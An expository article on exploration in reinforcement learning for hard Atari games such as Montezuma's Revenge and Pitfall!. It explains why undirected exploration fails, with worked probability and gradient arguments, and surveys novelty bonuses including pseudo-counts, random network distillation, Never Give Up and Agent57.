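# Hard-exploration Atari games and what undirected exploration misses

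## What the agents are, and what Montezuma's Revenge asks of them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. It can reinforce only behaviour that it has already tried, so researchers have studied since at least the early 1990s how likely an agent is to miss a rewarding behaviour that is many steps away.

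Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, became the usual tests of exploration. The best known is Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that Parker Brothers published in 1984, in which the player must make a long, exact series of moves to score the first points. For years, agents that varied their behaviour at random scored almost nothing on it. Agents with novelty bonuses, stored starting positions or archives of visited places later got much further, and some of them found bugs that gave unlimited points.

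### How the agents learn

At each decision, the agent observes the state of its environment, which in an Atari game is the picture on the screen, and picks one of a fixed set of actions. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, and most agents discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives on the i-th decision from now by γ^(i−1), where γ is slightly below 1. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) used γ = 0.99 for its Atari agent. At that setting, a reward of 1 on the seventieth decision is still worth about 0.5 at the start, so an agent that knew of the reward would have good reason to pursue it.

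A value-based agent estimates q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The standard example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which a team at DeepMind presented in 2015. After a decision, DQN moves q(s, a) towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. In a corridor of three cells with a coin in the last, the estimate for the final step rises the first time the agent reaches the coin. On a later pass, the estimate for the step before it rises too, because its target now includes the raised estimate, and the value spreads back to the entrance. Until the agent first reaches the coin, every reward in the formula is zero, and the arbitrary starting values determine which action looks best.

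The agent has to vary its actions to touch the coin at all. DQN uses epsilon-greedy, which takes the highest-rated action except in a small share ε of decisions, when it takes a random one. If ε is 0.1 and there are 18 actions, any particular action other than the highest-rated one comes up about once in 180 decisions, and a particular sequence of two such actions comes up about once in 32,400 tries.

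After an attempt, a policy-gradient agent adjusts its policy directly, shifting the parameters in the direction (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s). Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action it took, G is the return that followed, and b is a baseline, roughly the return the agent expected. Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability and expects 1 point. If it goes right and gets 3, G − b is +2, so the update makes "right" more likely; a return of 0 would make it less likely. If every return is 0 and the agent expects 0, G − b is always 0 and the reward does not change the policy.

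Policy-gradient training usually adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). With two actions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%, so the bonus discourages the policy from settling early on one action. Until the agent receives a reward from the game, only the bonus influences the policy, pushing it towards choosing every action equally often.

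### Undirected and directed exploration

Neither epsilon-greedy nor the entropy bonus involves any memory of where the agent has been. For a given ε, the chance of a random move in a room is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first. Researchers cite Thrun (1992), *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, for the distinction between this kind of undirected exploration and directed exploration. In a conference paper from the same period, Thrun and Moller argued that random actions waste much of an agent's time in regions it has already explored well while other regions remain poorly explored. "Exploration happens by chance and is thus undirected," they wrote. More efficient techniques use knowledge about the learning process itself to guide the search. Nearly thirty years later, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still sorted methods by the information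 the algorithm uses to choose an exploratory action.

Undirected exploration means trying new behaviour by chance alone, with no record of what the agent has tried. Directed exploration uses such a record, which may be a count of visits, the errors of a predictive model, or an archive of places reached. The difference is large even in a bare corridor. An agent that steps left or right on a coin flip will typically be about 10 cells from its starting point after 100 steps and about 100 cells away after 10,000, because most of its steps cancel out. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell it has visited least is 100 cells away after 100 steps.

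Undirected exploration still makes progress where rewards are close together. The agent randomly varies what its current policy does, so each reward it learns to collect shifts the region it explores. Progress becomes difficult when the next reward lies outside that region.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It is a software layer around Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator, that lets a single agent play dozens of games through the same interface. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that it is appealing because the games vary widely, challenge humans, and were made by an independent party, so no experimenter could shape a game to suit an algorithm.

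The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is the change in the game's score. Many agents, including DQN, keep only the sign of that change, so gains of 100 and 300 points both count as 1. Machado and colleagues warned that a high score does not always reflect good play, because in some games an agent scores best by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the aim of the game.

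Researchers measure training in frames, which are single images of the game. An agent usually chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The usual training run of 200 million frames therefore includes 50 million decisions and equals about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed.

The first version of the environment was fully deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same inputs always produced the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen. To show how far this could go, some of the 2017 paper's authors had built an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of play in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of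 55 games.

The remedy was sticky actions, a rule under which the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 at each frame and repeats the previous one. A new action therefore often starts a frame or so late, and the agent cannot predict when. Machado and colleagues compared scores with and without the rule after 50 million frames. The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN, which reacts to what is on the screen, went from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. The rule also changes what a score on Montezuma's Revenge measures. If a memorised route had 70 decisions and each of them changed the action, the chance that all 70 would start without delay is 0.75^70, or about two in a billion. An agent that has learned the room can see that a jump started late and correct for it.

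### The first room and the rest of the pyramid

The player controls an explorer, Panama Joe, who starts on a platform at the top of a room with ladders, a rope and a skull that patrols the floor. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the Australian National University, set out the route to the first reward. Joe has to:

1. climb down the ladder beneath the starting platform;
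2. jump to the hanging rope, and from there to a raised platform on the right;
3. climb down a second ladder to the floor;
4. walk left and jump over the skull;
5. climb a third ladder and take the golden key.

Joe earns 100 points for collecting the key and nothing before that. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. Joe loses a life if he touches the skull or falls too far. The exits are two locked doors in the upper corners of the same room, so after collecting the key he must go most of the way back, past the skull again, to open one of them for 300 points.

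In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) called Montezuma's Revenge perhaps the hardest game in the environment. They counted it among five "hard" games out of sixty, meaning games that epsilon-greedy explores inefficiently. Random exploration can still make some progress in the first room. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, but Sasikumar's epsilon-greedy baseline, a simpler learner with hand-designed image features, learned to take the key consistently, though it rarely left the room.

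The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid, with rows of three, five, seven and nine. According to Lintunen and Machado, Joe must get from the middle of the top row to the bottom left corner to finish the level, passing through at least 15 rooms. Some rooms are dark unless he has found a torch. He also needs three of the level's four keys, and he must keep two of them until the third-to-last room. Saving keys is difficult for an agent trained on points, because each door it opens early earns an immediate reward but uses up a key it will need later.

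Other games make different demands, and three of them recur in the research:

- **Pitfall!** sends the player through a jungle of deadly pools and holes in the ground, with a second route underground, and its hazards take points away, so that random play ends below zero.
- **Private Eye** casts the player as an investigator who must find his way through streets, parks and secret passages to the items that solve a case; the gun, an early milestone, takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions.
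- **Venture** starts the player as an unarmed dot among goblins, and the first reward is a treasure inside one of the rooms, where the player has a weapon but earns nothing for destroying the monsters.

### Distance and exploits

A behaviour's distance is the number of specific decisions an agent must make, with no reward along the way, to get from what its current policy does to that behaviour. For an untrained agent, the distance is about 70 to the key in Montezuma's Revenge and about 600 to the gun in Private Eye. Distance changes as the agent learns. Once it fetches the key reliably, the distance to the door is only the walk back, and the whole level becomes a series of gaps between rewards. If every ladder gave a few points, the agent would face hardly any distance.

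A reward can be many decisions away without requiring a specific sequence of actions. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only at the far side, but nearly every decision on the way is "up", so a policy that happens to favour that action gets across. The number of decisions also depends on what the agent can choose. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns longer manoeuvres, such as moving right and down a ladder, and can pick one as a single decision, so the key is only a handful of decisions away.

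Distance gives only a rough idea of the odds. Several actions often have the same effect, and Joe can wait or take a step too many without harm, so a player who pressed buttons at random would do far better than if exactly one of the 18 actions were right at each of 70 decisions. In that case, the player would succeed about once in 10^88 attempts, and a full training run allows only about 700,000 attempts of that length. Sasikumar's baseline found the key, which it would never have done at those odds.

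An exploit is a way of gaining reward that the designers did not intend. In the Arcade Learning Environment the reward is the score, so points from a bug count the same as points from a treasure. Some exploits are easy to reach. A loop of small rewards may be a few moves from ordinary play, and an undirected agent will often fall into it. Other exploits depend on exact timing. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q\*bert that a player triggers with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Sticky actions make such a sequence harder to carry out, and an undirected agent would first have to produce it by accident.

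## Random exploration and scores near zero, 2013 to 2018

DeepMind first trained a deep Q-network on Atari games in 2013. Over the next five years, networks and learning rules improved much faster than exploration methods. Sasikumar observed in 2017 that, until very recently, even sophisticated algorithms had relied on simple, undirected exploration in large tasks. This was enough to match or beat human players on many games, but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, where an average human scores 4,753 and 6,464 respectively.

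### What the agents scored

Bellemare and colleagues ran DQN and A3C on 60 games for 200 million frames each. A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic) is a policy-gradient agent in which several copies play at once and update one shared policy, and it needs an entropy bonus to produce sensible results. With sticky actions, DQN averaged 0.02 points on Montezuma's Revenge and A3C averaged 0.06. The key is worth 100 points, so A3C's average is equivalent to collecting one key in about 1,700 games. Sticky actions did not cause the low scores, since the averages without them were 0.00 for DQN and 0.17 for A3C.

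In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to DQN in one agent and compared it with DQN and with agents that had only one or two of the improvements. They took the best version of each agent from a run of 200 million frames and averaged its score over 200 games. Each game began with up to 30 idle actions, which adds less randomness than sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN and four of the improved agents scored 0, while Rainbow scored 384.

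The longest run was a baseline in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a novelty bonus that rewards the agent for reaching screens it has rarely seen. The baseline agent learned from the game score alone, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. It trained for 1.97 billion frames, about ten times the usual amount, with 128 games running in parallel, sticky actions and a small entropy bonus.

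| Agent | Frames | Test conditions | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | sticky actions | 0.02 | −84.4 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| A3C | 200 million | sticky actions | 0.06 | −8.8 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| DQN | 200 million | idle actions at the start | 0 | −286.1 | Hessel and colleagues |
| Rainbow | 200 million | idle actions at the start | 384 | 0 | Hessel and colleagues |
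| Rainbow | 200 million | starts from human play | 154 | −37.6 | Hessel and colleagues |
| PPO | 1.97 billion | sticky actions | 2,497 | 0 | Burda and colleagues |

Rainbow's score of 384 on Montezuma's Revenge is close to the 400 points a player earns for taking the key and opening one door. One of its components, Noisy Nets, replaces epsilon-greedy with learned random noise in the network's weights, but that alone does not explain the gain. An agent with only the noise scored 0, while an epsilon-greedy agent that predicted the whole distribution of returns instead of their average scored 367. Rainbow's score also depended partly on its usual starting point, and it fell to 154 when Hessel and colleagues started the agent from positions early in a human expert's game. Under the same test, A3C's published score was 67 on Montezuma's Revenge and −78.5 on Pitfall!.

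### Whether more samples helped

Longer training probably did raise scores on Montezuma's Revenge, up to a point. PPO's 2,497 is far above any score from the 200-million-frame runs, though still only about half the human average. Burda and colleagues note that other agents without special exploration methods also reliably reach about 2,500, including IMPALA, a DeepMind system that trains one policy on play from many machines.

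The comparison does not isolate the effect of more samples, because the long PPO run also differed from the earlier runs in other ways, including its discount factor of 0.999, where DQN and Rainbow used 0.99. A reward 300 decisions away keeps 74% of its value with a discount factor of 0.999 but only 5% with 0.99, so an agent using 0.99 has little incentive to pursue it even if it has learned how to reach it. Burda and colleagues found that the higher discount factor greatly improved their agent with an exploration bonus, but they did not test plain PPO at both settings.

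On other games, the extra play did not help. PPO finished at 0 on Pitfall! and at 0 on Venture, where humans average 1,188. It scored 105 on Private Eye, compared with a human score of 69,571. On Gravitar, however, PPO scored 3,426, slightly above the human score of 3,351.

Burda and colleagues also question whether the early zeros on Montezuma's Revenge show a failure of exploration. They estimate that an agent pressing buttons at random takes the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. If a step is one decision, 50 million decisions of random play should yield a hundred or more keys. DQN had far fewer to learn from. Its probability of acting randomly, ε, falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million decisions, so it played largely at random only long enough to find the key once or twice. After that, it based nine in ten decisions on value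 estimates trained on almost no reward.

DQN also learned little from the rewards it found, because its memory mixed them with many other decisions. It stores the last million decisions and trains on 32 drawn at random after every four new ones, so it replays each decision about eight times before discarding it. Eight small corrections teach it little about reaching a key, and each one carries value back by only one decision on a route of about 70. Better learning rules could therefore help in the first room without better exploration, which fits the scores of 367 and 384. Beyond that room the rewards are further apart, and the low chance of reaching them at random limits scores more than the learning rule does.

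### The chance of a first reward

Suppose an agent choosing at random has a one in three chance of being right at each decision, and a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. It will make ten right decisions in a row once in 3^10 = 59,049 tries on average, and twenty in a row once in 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. A training run of 50 million decisions allows 2.5 million tries of 20 decisions each. The agent can therefore expect about 42 successes at the ten-decision task, which is enough to learn from, but only 0.0007 at the twenty-decision task, so it will almost certainly never see that reward.

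A run ten times as long raises the expected successes on the twenty-decision task only to 0.007. The longest sequence that an agent can expect to complete once in M tries is log M / log 3 decisions, which is 13.4 for 2.5 million tries and 15.5 for 25 million. Ten times the computation therefore lets random play complete sequences only about two decisions longer. This helps little unless a reward lies just past the old limit, in which case the gain can be large, because the agent learns to collect the reward and explores from there.

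Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied the same reasoning to the first room. They wrote the chance of getting the key as a product of five chances, one for each stage of the route. They report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. If an attempt lasts about 100 steps, that is one success in 5,000 attempts. If the five stages were equally likely to succeed, each would succeed between one time in five and one time in six. Getting through five such stages is far more likely than making 70 exact decisions by chance.

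Burda and colleagues' estimates suggest that random play leaves the first room about ten times less often than it takes the key. If leaving each further room were another ten times rarer, random play from the start would need billions of steps to leave the fourth of the level's 24 rooms. A random agent is much more likely to score if it starts closer to the rewards. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started a random agent from 100 saved positions in a human player's game, and it averaged 177 points.

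### When the search time grows exponentially

Salimans and Chen also tested the argument in a toy task called the blind cliff walk, which Schaul and colleagues had introduced in 2015. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states and has two actions. One moves it to the next state, and the other throws it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and the agent cannot apply what it learns in one state to another. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40.

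They trained a policy on the task with a standard policy-gradient optimiser and measured how many steps it needed before it solved the walk with 95% probability, taking the geometric mean of 20 runs at each size. The number of steps grew exponentially with N when every attempt began at the first state, but only quadratically when attempts began from states further along the row. Starting from later states is also the idea behind their method for Montezuma's Revenge.

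Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning, the update rule that DQN later used with a neural network. He showed that in a class of tasks, if all of an agent's estimates start at zero, the time it needs to find the goal grows exponentially with the length of the path there. The agent has no reason to prefer any action until it first reaches the goal, because its estimates are all equal, so its first search is a random walk.

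In a corridor where a wrong step sets the agent back only one cell, a random walk's search time grows with the square of the distance. It grows exponentially when mistakes set the agent back much further, as on the cliff, where one error wipes out all the progress so far. A task where most actions lead away from the goal has a similar effect. Montezuma's Revenge is somewhere between the corridor and the cliff. A wrong step on the floor is easy to undo, but if Joe falls or touches the skull, he loses a life and is sent back.

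### What the gradient does with a rare reward

A policy-gradient agent has a second problem once a good action has become unlikely. If the agent never samples the reward, all the returns are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. If it occasionally samples the reward, learning is still slow.

Let the better action pay D more on average than the other. A softmax policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions only the difference θ between the scores matters, and the probability of the better action is

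p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The expected return is a constant plus D·p. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient of the expected return is D·p(1 − p). Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 moves θ at exactly that speed, and p then moves p(1 − p) times as fast as θ. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = D·p²(1 − p)².

One of the two factors of p arises because an agent can learn from the better action only when it takes that action, which happens with probability p. The other comes from the softmax curve, which is nearly flat at its lower end, so a given change in θ moves a small probability less than a moderate one.

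While p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dp/dt = D·p². The solution is 1/p₀ − 1/p = D·t, where p₀ is the starting probability, so the action takes a time of about 1/(D·p₀) to become common. With D = 1, the full equation gives 108 units of time for p to rise from 0.01 to one half, 1,013 units from 0.001, and about a million from one in a million. An action that is ten times less likely at the start takes about ten times longer to learn, even if the agent measures its payoff perfectly.

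The same calculation covers a sequence of decisions. Take the cliff walk with N states, a reward of D at the end and probability p of the right action in each state, so that the whole walk succeeds with probability P = p^N. The gradient for the score in any one state is D·P(1 − p), and summing the effects over all the states gives

dP/dt = N·D·P²(1 − p)².

For N = 20, p = ½ and D = 1, the gradient in each state is about 0.0000005, and the policy takes roughly 200,000 units of time to start improving noticeably. For N = 40, it takes more than 100 billion. These figures use the exact gradient, so they do not depend on sampling luck.

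Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021) made the point rigorously in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. They constructed a chain on which a policy that seldom picks the forward action earns far less than the best policy, yet has a gradient exponentially small in the chain's length. That gradient is almost the same as the gradient at the best policy. Most of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature do not solve the problem. Some optimisers rescale small gradients, but an agent estimates its gradient from samples, and on a long chain rescaling has no effect because the estimate is exactly zero in nearly every batch.

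An untrained agent in a single state will soon try each action, because it starts with all of them about equally likely. The 1/p delay matters when training has pushed an action's probability down, or when the "action" is really a long manoeuvre whose probability was tiny from the beginning. The entropy bonus guards against the first case but does little about the second, because even a policy that chooses uniformly among 18 actions is very unlikely to complete a long, exact manoeuvre.

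### Penalties that teach an agent to stay put

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the score stays flat, so the agent gets no information about which way to go. Pitfall! is worse because the early rewards are misleading. An agent that moves at random hits hazards before it finds any treasure, so it learns that moving loses points.

Penalties can make exploring score worse than standing still. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a walk towards the nearest treasure incurs one 100-point penalty on average and reaches the treasure, worth 4,000 points, once in 1,000 tries. The average walk then scores 4 − 100 = −96, while standing still scores 0. An agent that maximises its score should stand still, at least until it can reach the treasure more than once in 40 tries. If the agent keeps only the sign of each reward, the treasure counts as +1 and each penalty as −1. The average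 walk then earns −0.999, and exploring would break even only if every walk reached the treasure.

A reward like this is deceptive because following its local slope leads away from the best behaviour. In the two-action equation, D is now negative for exploring, so the probability of exploring falls. Starting from one half with D = −1, it drops to 0.001 after about 1,000 units of time. If the agent later became good enough to earn 1 more reward by exploring than by standing still, it would need another 1,000 units to bring the probability back to one half. For most of that time it would hardly explore, so it would also be slow to get better at exploring.

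In the tests with idle starts, DQN lost 286 points on Pitfall!, while Rainbow and two other improved agents finished at 0.0, and PPO scored 0 after 1.97 billion frames. These scores mean that the extra training taught the agents to avoid the penalties but did not lead them to any treasure they could learn to collect. The agents did not necessarily stand still, since one that wandered safely without reaching a treasure would also score 0.

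Agents have a simpler reason to stand still in other games. Hosu and Rebedea point out that an agent that does nothing in Breakout or Pong soon loses points or the game, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it loses nothing. An idle DQN agent also fills its memory with idle moments, leaving less room for the rare useful ones, so Hosu and Rebedea cut their training episodes to 30 seconds of play. Their agent for Montezuma's Revenge learned to collect nearby rewards but not to avoid monsters. They attribute the failure mostly to the game not deducting points for a lost life.

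### Four groups of games

Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. Their first division was between games in which local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring policy and games in which it is not. They then split each side in two:

- **Human-optimal** games are easy to explore, and the agent scores well by playing as the designers intended. Boxing is an example.
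- **Score-exploit** games, such as Kung-Fu Master, are also easy to explore, but the agent maximises its score without achieving the game's stated objective.
- **Dense-reward** games are hard to explore although points come often. The group has ten games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert, Frostbite and H.E.R.O.
- **Sparse-reward** games are hard to explore and pay rarely. They are Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

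In a hard game with dense rewards, the agent always has something to learn from. It improves steadily at first, but the best play lies beyond small variations on what it already does. Better learning can still raise its score substantially. In tests by Hessel and colleagues, Rainbow improved on DQN's score from 797 to 9,591 on Frostbite, from 13,117 to 33,818 on Q\*bert and from 20,438 to 55,887 on H.E.R.O., without keeping any record of where it had been.

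In games with sparse rewards, where an agent goes for long stretches with nothing to learn from, the same improvements had erratic results. On Venture, DQN scored 163, Rainbow scored 5.5, and the agent that predicted the distribution of returns scored 1,107, close to the human average. On Private Eye, that agent scored 15,173 and Rainbow only 4,234. Scores would vary this way if a few early discoveries decided the outcome of a run, since an agent can start to improve only after it happens to find a first reward.

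The groups classify games by how hard they are to explore, but an agent can score poorly for other reasons. Bellemare and colleagues count an agent as failing on a game when it does not score at least 50% better than random play. By this standard, DQN failed on ten games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Gravitar. The ten also included Tennis, Ice Hockey and Double Dunk, which are in neither of the hard groups.

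Undirected methods do not all fail on the same games. On Freeway, DQN averaged about 30 points after 200 million frames and A3C averaged 0.00, probably because they use different kinds of randomness. DQN's epsilon-greedy policy mostly moves the chicken up, and so across the road, if the initial value estimates happen to favour "up". A3C's entropy bonus favours an even mix of actions, in which steps up and down mostly cancel. Luck with the initial estimates seems to matter among value-based agents. In tests with idle starts, five of the six agents that Hessel and colleagues compared with Rainbow scored between 30.8 and 33.6 on Freeway, and the sixth, a variant with a different network layout, scored 0.

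## Bonuses for novelty, 2016 to 2026

A novelty bonus is a reward that the agent computes for itself, so it has something to learn from before the game gives any reward. The agent trains on r + β·b, where r is the reward from the game, b is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them, and β sets the bonus's weight. On the way to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent gets small bonuses for reaching the rope, the far platform and the floor, so it no longer has to make 70 decisions without any reward. The learning rule stays the same, so the bonus works with both DQN and policy-gradient agents. The hard part is measuring how familiar a state is when the agent sees only images.

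### Pseudo-counts

In a small maze, an agent can count the number of times N that it has taken each action in each state. A method that Strehl and Littman published in 2008 adds β/√N to the action's value in that state. They proved a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because uncertainty about an average does too. Counting fails on Atari screens because a skull that has moved a few pixels makes a new image, so nearly every count stays at zero.

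Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated the count from a density model, a program that gives each image a probability based on the images seen so far. Their model shrank the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicted each pixel from four of its neighbours, and multiplied the pixel probabilities together.

Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N sightings of this screen among n in total, then ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

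N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If a screen made up 2 of the first 100, then ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. Real screens have tiny probabilities, so N is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1) and depends only on the relative increase in probability. A screen whose probability doubles after one sighting has a pseudo-count of about 1, and one whose probability rises by 1% has a pseudo-count of about 100. Since the model predicts pixels from their surroundings, a screen the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it looks like familiar ones.

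The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one sighting and 0.005 after a hundred. For comparison, the key is worth 1 to an agent that keeps only the sign of each reward.

To check that pseudo-counts behaved like real counts, Bellemare and colleagues ran a fixed routine in Freeway. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and spent about 140,000 frames at its starting position, and the pseudo-count was correctly higher for the starting position. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but this matters little because β rescales the bonus.

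On Montezuma's Revenge, the team added the bonus to an improved version of DQN and tracked Joe's location through the emulator's memory, which the agent could not see. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points by then and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Rainbow, which had no bonus, scored 384 after 200 million frames.

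In addition to the bonus, the team mixed each learning target with the full return the agent received by the end of the game, which carries reward back along a long route faster than DQN's one-step updates. Without this mixing, the bonus agent still explored far more than the plain one, but its value estimates deteriorated and its score fell quickly.

The bonus gave mixed results with A3C, the policy-gradient agent. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, it raised the average score on Freeway from 0 to 27, on Enduro from 0 to 749 and on Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956. But it cut the average on H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077 and on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706. On Pitfall! the average fell from −9 to −156, probably because an agent that moves more hits more hazards. A3C failed to beat random play by 50% on 15 of the 60 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

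On Montezuma's Revenge, A3C with the bonus averaged 142.5 points when a lost life counted as the end of the game during training, a common setting, and 1,127 when the game continued after a death. If a lost life ends the game, an agent that dies loses every future reward, including bonuses, so it has a strong reason to avoid the risky moves that lead to new rooms.

### Random network distillation

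Burda and colleagues, who also ran the long PPO baseline, designed a simpler measure of familiarity in 2018. Their method, random network distillation (RND), has three steps:

1. Create a neural network f with random weights and never change it. It turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor f̂, to produce the same numbers for the screens that the agent visits.
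3. Give the agent a bonus equal to the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The predictor becomes accurate on screens like those it has trained on. Its error is small in the first room after many visits and large when Joe enters a room for the first time. The predictor's weights therefore act as the record of where the agent has been.

Burda and colleagues also kept separate value estimates for the game reward and the bonus, so that each could have its own discount factor and treat the end of a game differently. Bonuses were counted past the end of a game. Dying was then only a mild penalty, because the agent restarted in a familiar room where it received only small bonuses. If the count had stopped at "game over", every death would have been a large penalty. The game reward was counted only to the end of each game, as usual, because otherwise an agent could collect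 an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

RND and the plain PPO baseline trained under the same conditions for 1.97 billion frames. RND averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, 1,859 on Venture, where PPO scored 0, and 8,666 on Private Eye, where PPO scored 105. RND made little difference on Gravitar (3,906 against PPO's 3,426), Solaris (3,282 against 3,387) and Pitfall! (−3 against 0).

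Later papers give RND's score on Montezuma's Revenge as either 8,152 or 11,347. The higher figure probably comes from one of the larger runs by Burda and colleagues, which used up to 1,024 parallel games instead of 128. Both scores are well above the human average, but only 8,152 was obtained under the same conditions as PPO's 2,497, so the bonus accounts for a gain of about 5,700 points. The RND agent occasionally finished the first level.

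Once the agent had learned to collect the rewards it could reach, it began to seek out danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments stay rare in an agent's experience because they often end in death, so the predictor still predicts them poorly and the bonus stays high.

### Screens that stay new for ever

A bonus for prediction errors can trap an agent in front of anything random. The usual example is a television showing static. Every image is new and no model can predict the next one, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus for as long as it watches.

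RND avoids one version of this problem. Many earlier methods predicted the next screen from the current screen and the action, so randomness in the game produced errors that training could not remove. Burda and colleagues tested a bonus of that kind, and it averaged only 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent often moved back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict exactly when the screen would change. RND's predictor has to match a fixed function of the current screen, so two familiar rooms both have a low error even when chance decides which one comes next.

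The static itself remains a problem, however, because each image of it is new. The predictor can learn roughly how the random network responds to static in general, but its error falls slowly and may never get as low as it does for a familiar room. Standard Atari games contain little randomness of this sort, so good results on them give little evidence about how a bonus would work in a noisier setting.

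### Never Give Up and Agent57

Pseudo-counts and RND both measure novelty over the agent's whole lifetime, so the bonus in the early rooms disappears after enough games. The agent then has no reward to guide it back through those rooms to the edge of what it has explored. If it learned to reach the fifth room only because of the bonus, it may forget how once the bonus has faded.

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *Never Give Up* (2020) by combining lifetime novelty with novelty inside the current game. Their agent stores the states it reaches in a memory that it clears when the game ends. At each step, it compares the present state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory and computes a bonus of about 1/√(sum of the similarities), where the sum works like a pseudo-count for that game alone. A state unlike any earlier one in the same game earns a large bonus,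 even if the agent has visited it in thousands of previous games. The agent then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on the RND error, so lifetime novelty can raise the bonus but not reduce it.

The similarity measure ignores most of what the agent cannot influence. A network learns to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive screens, and the agent compares states using that network's internal features. Passing traffic is little help in predicting that action, so the features tend to leave it out.

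The system also trains 32 related policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the bonus. One of them has β = 0 and plays only for the score. The exploring policies find rewards, and the others learn from that experience without seeking novelty.

*Never Give Up* reported an agent that performed about twice as well as its base agent on the hard-exploration games and averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!. No earlier agent had scored above zero on that game without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. Each run took 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of continuous play.

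Agent57, which the same group published a few months later, changed how the system divides its time among the policies. A selection rule tracks each policy's recent game scores and runs the most successful policies more often, so easy games soon get little exploration while hard ones continue to get more. The group also used separate networks to estimate the value of the game reward and of the bonus, which made training more stable when the two differed greatly in size.

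Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It averaged 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 on Pitfall!, roughly two and three times the human averages. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, scored higher on average across the set but got 0 on both games. Agent57 passed the human score on Skiing last, after about 78 billion frames, or some 41 years of play. It was tested with randomised game starts but without sticky actions, so its scores are not directly comparable with RND's.

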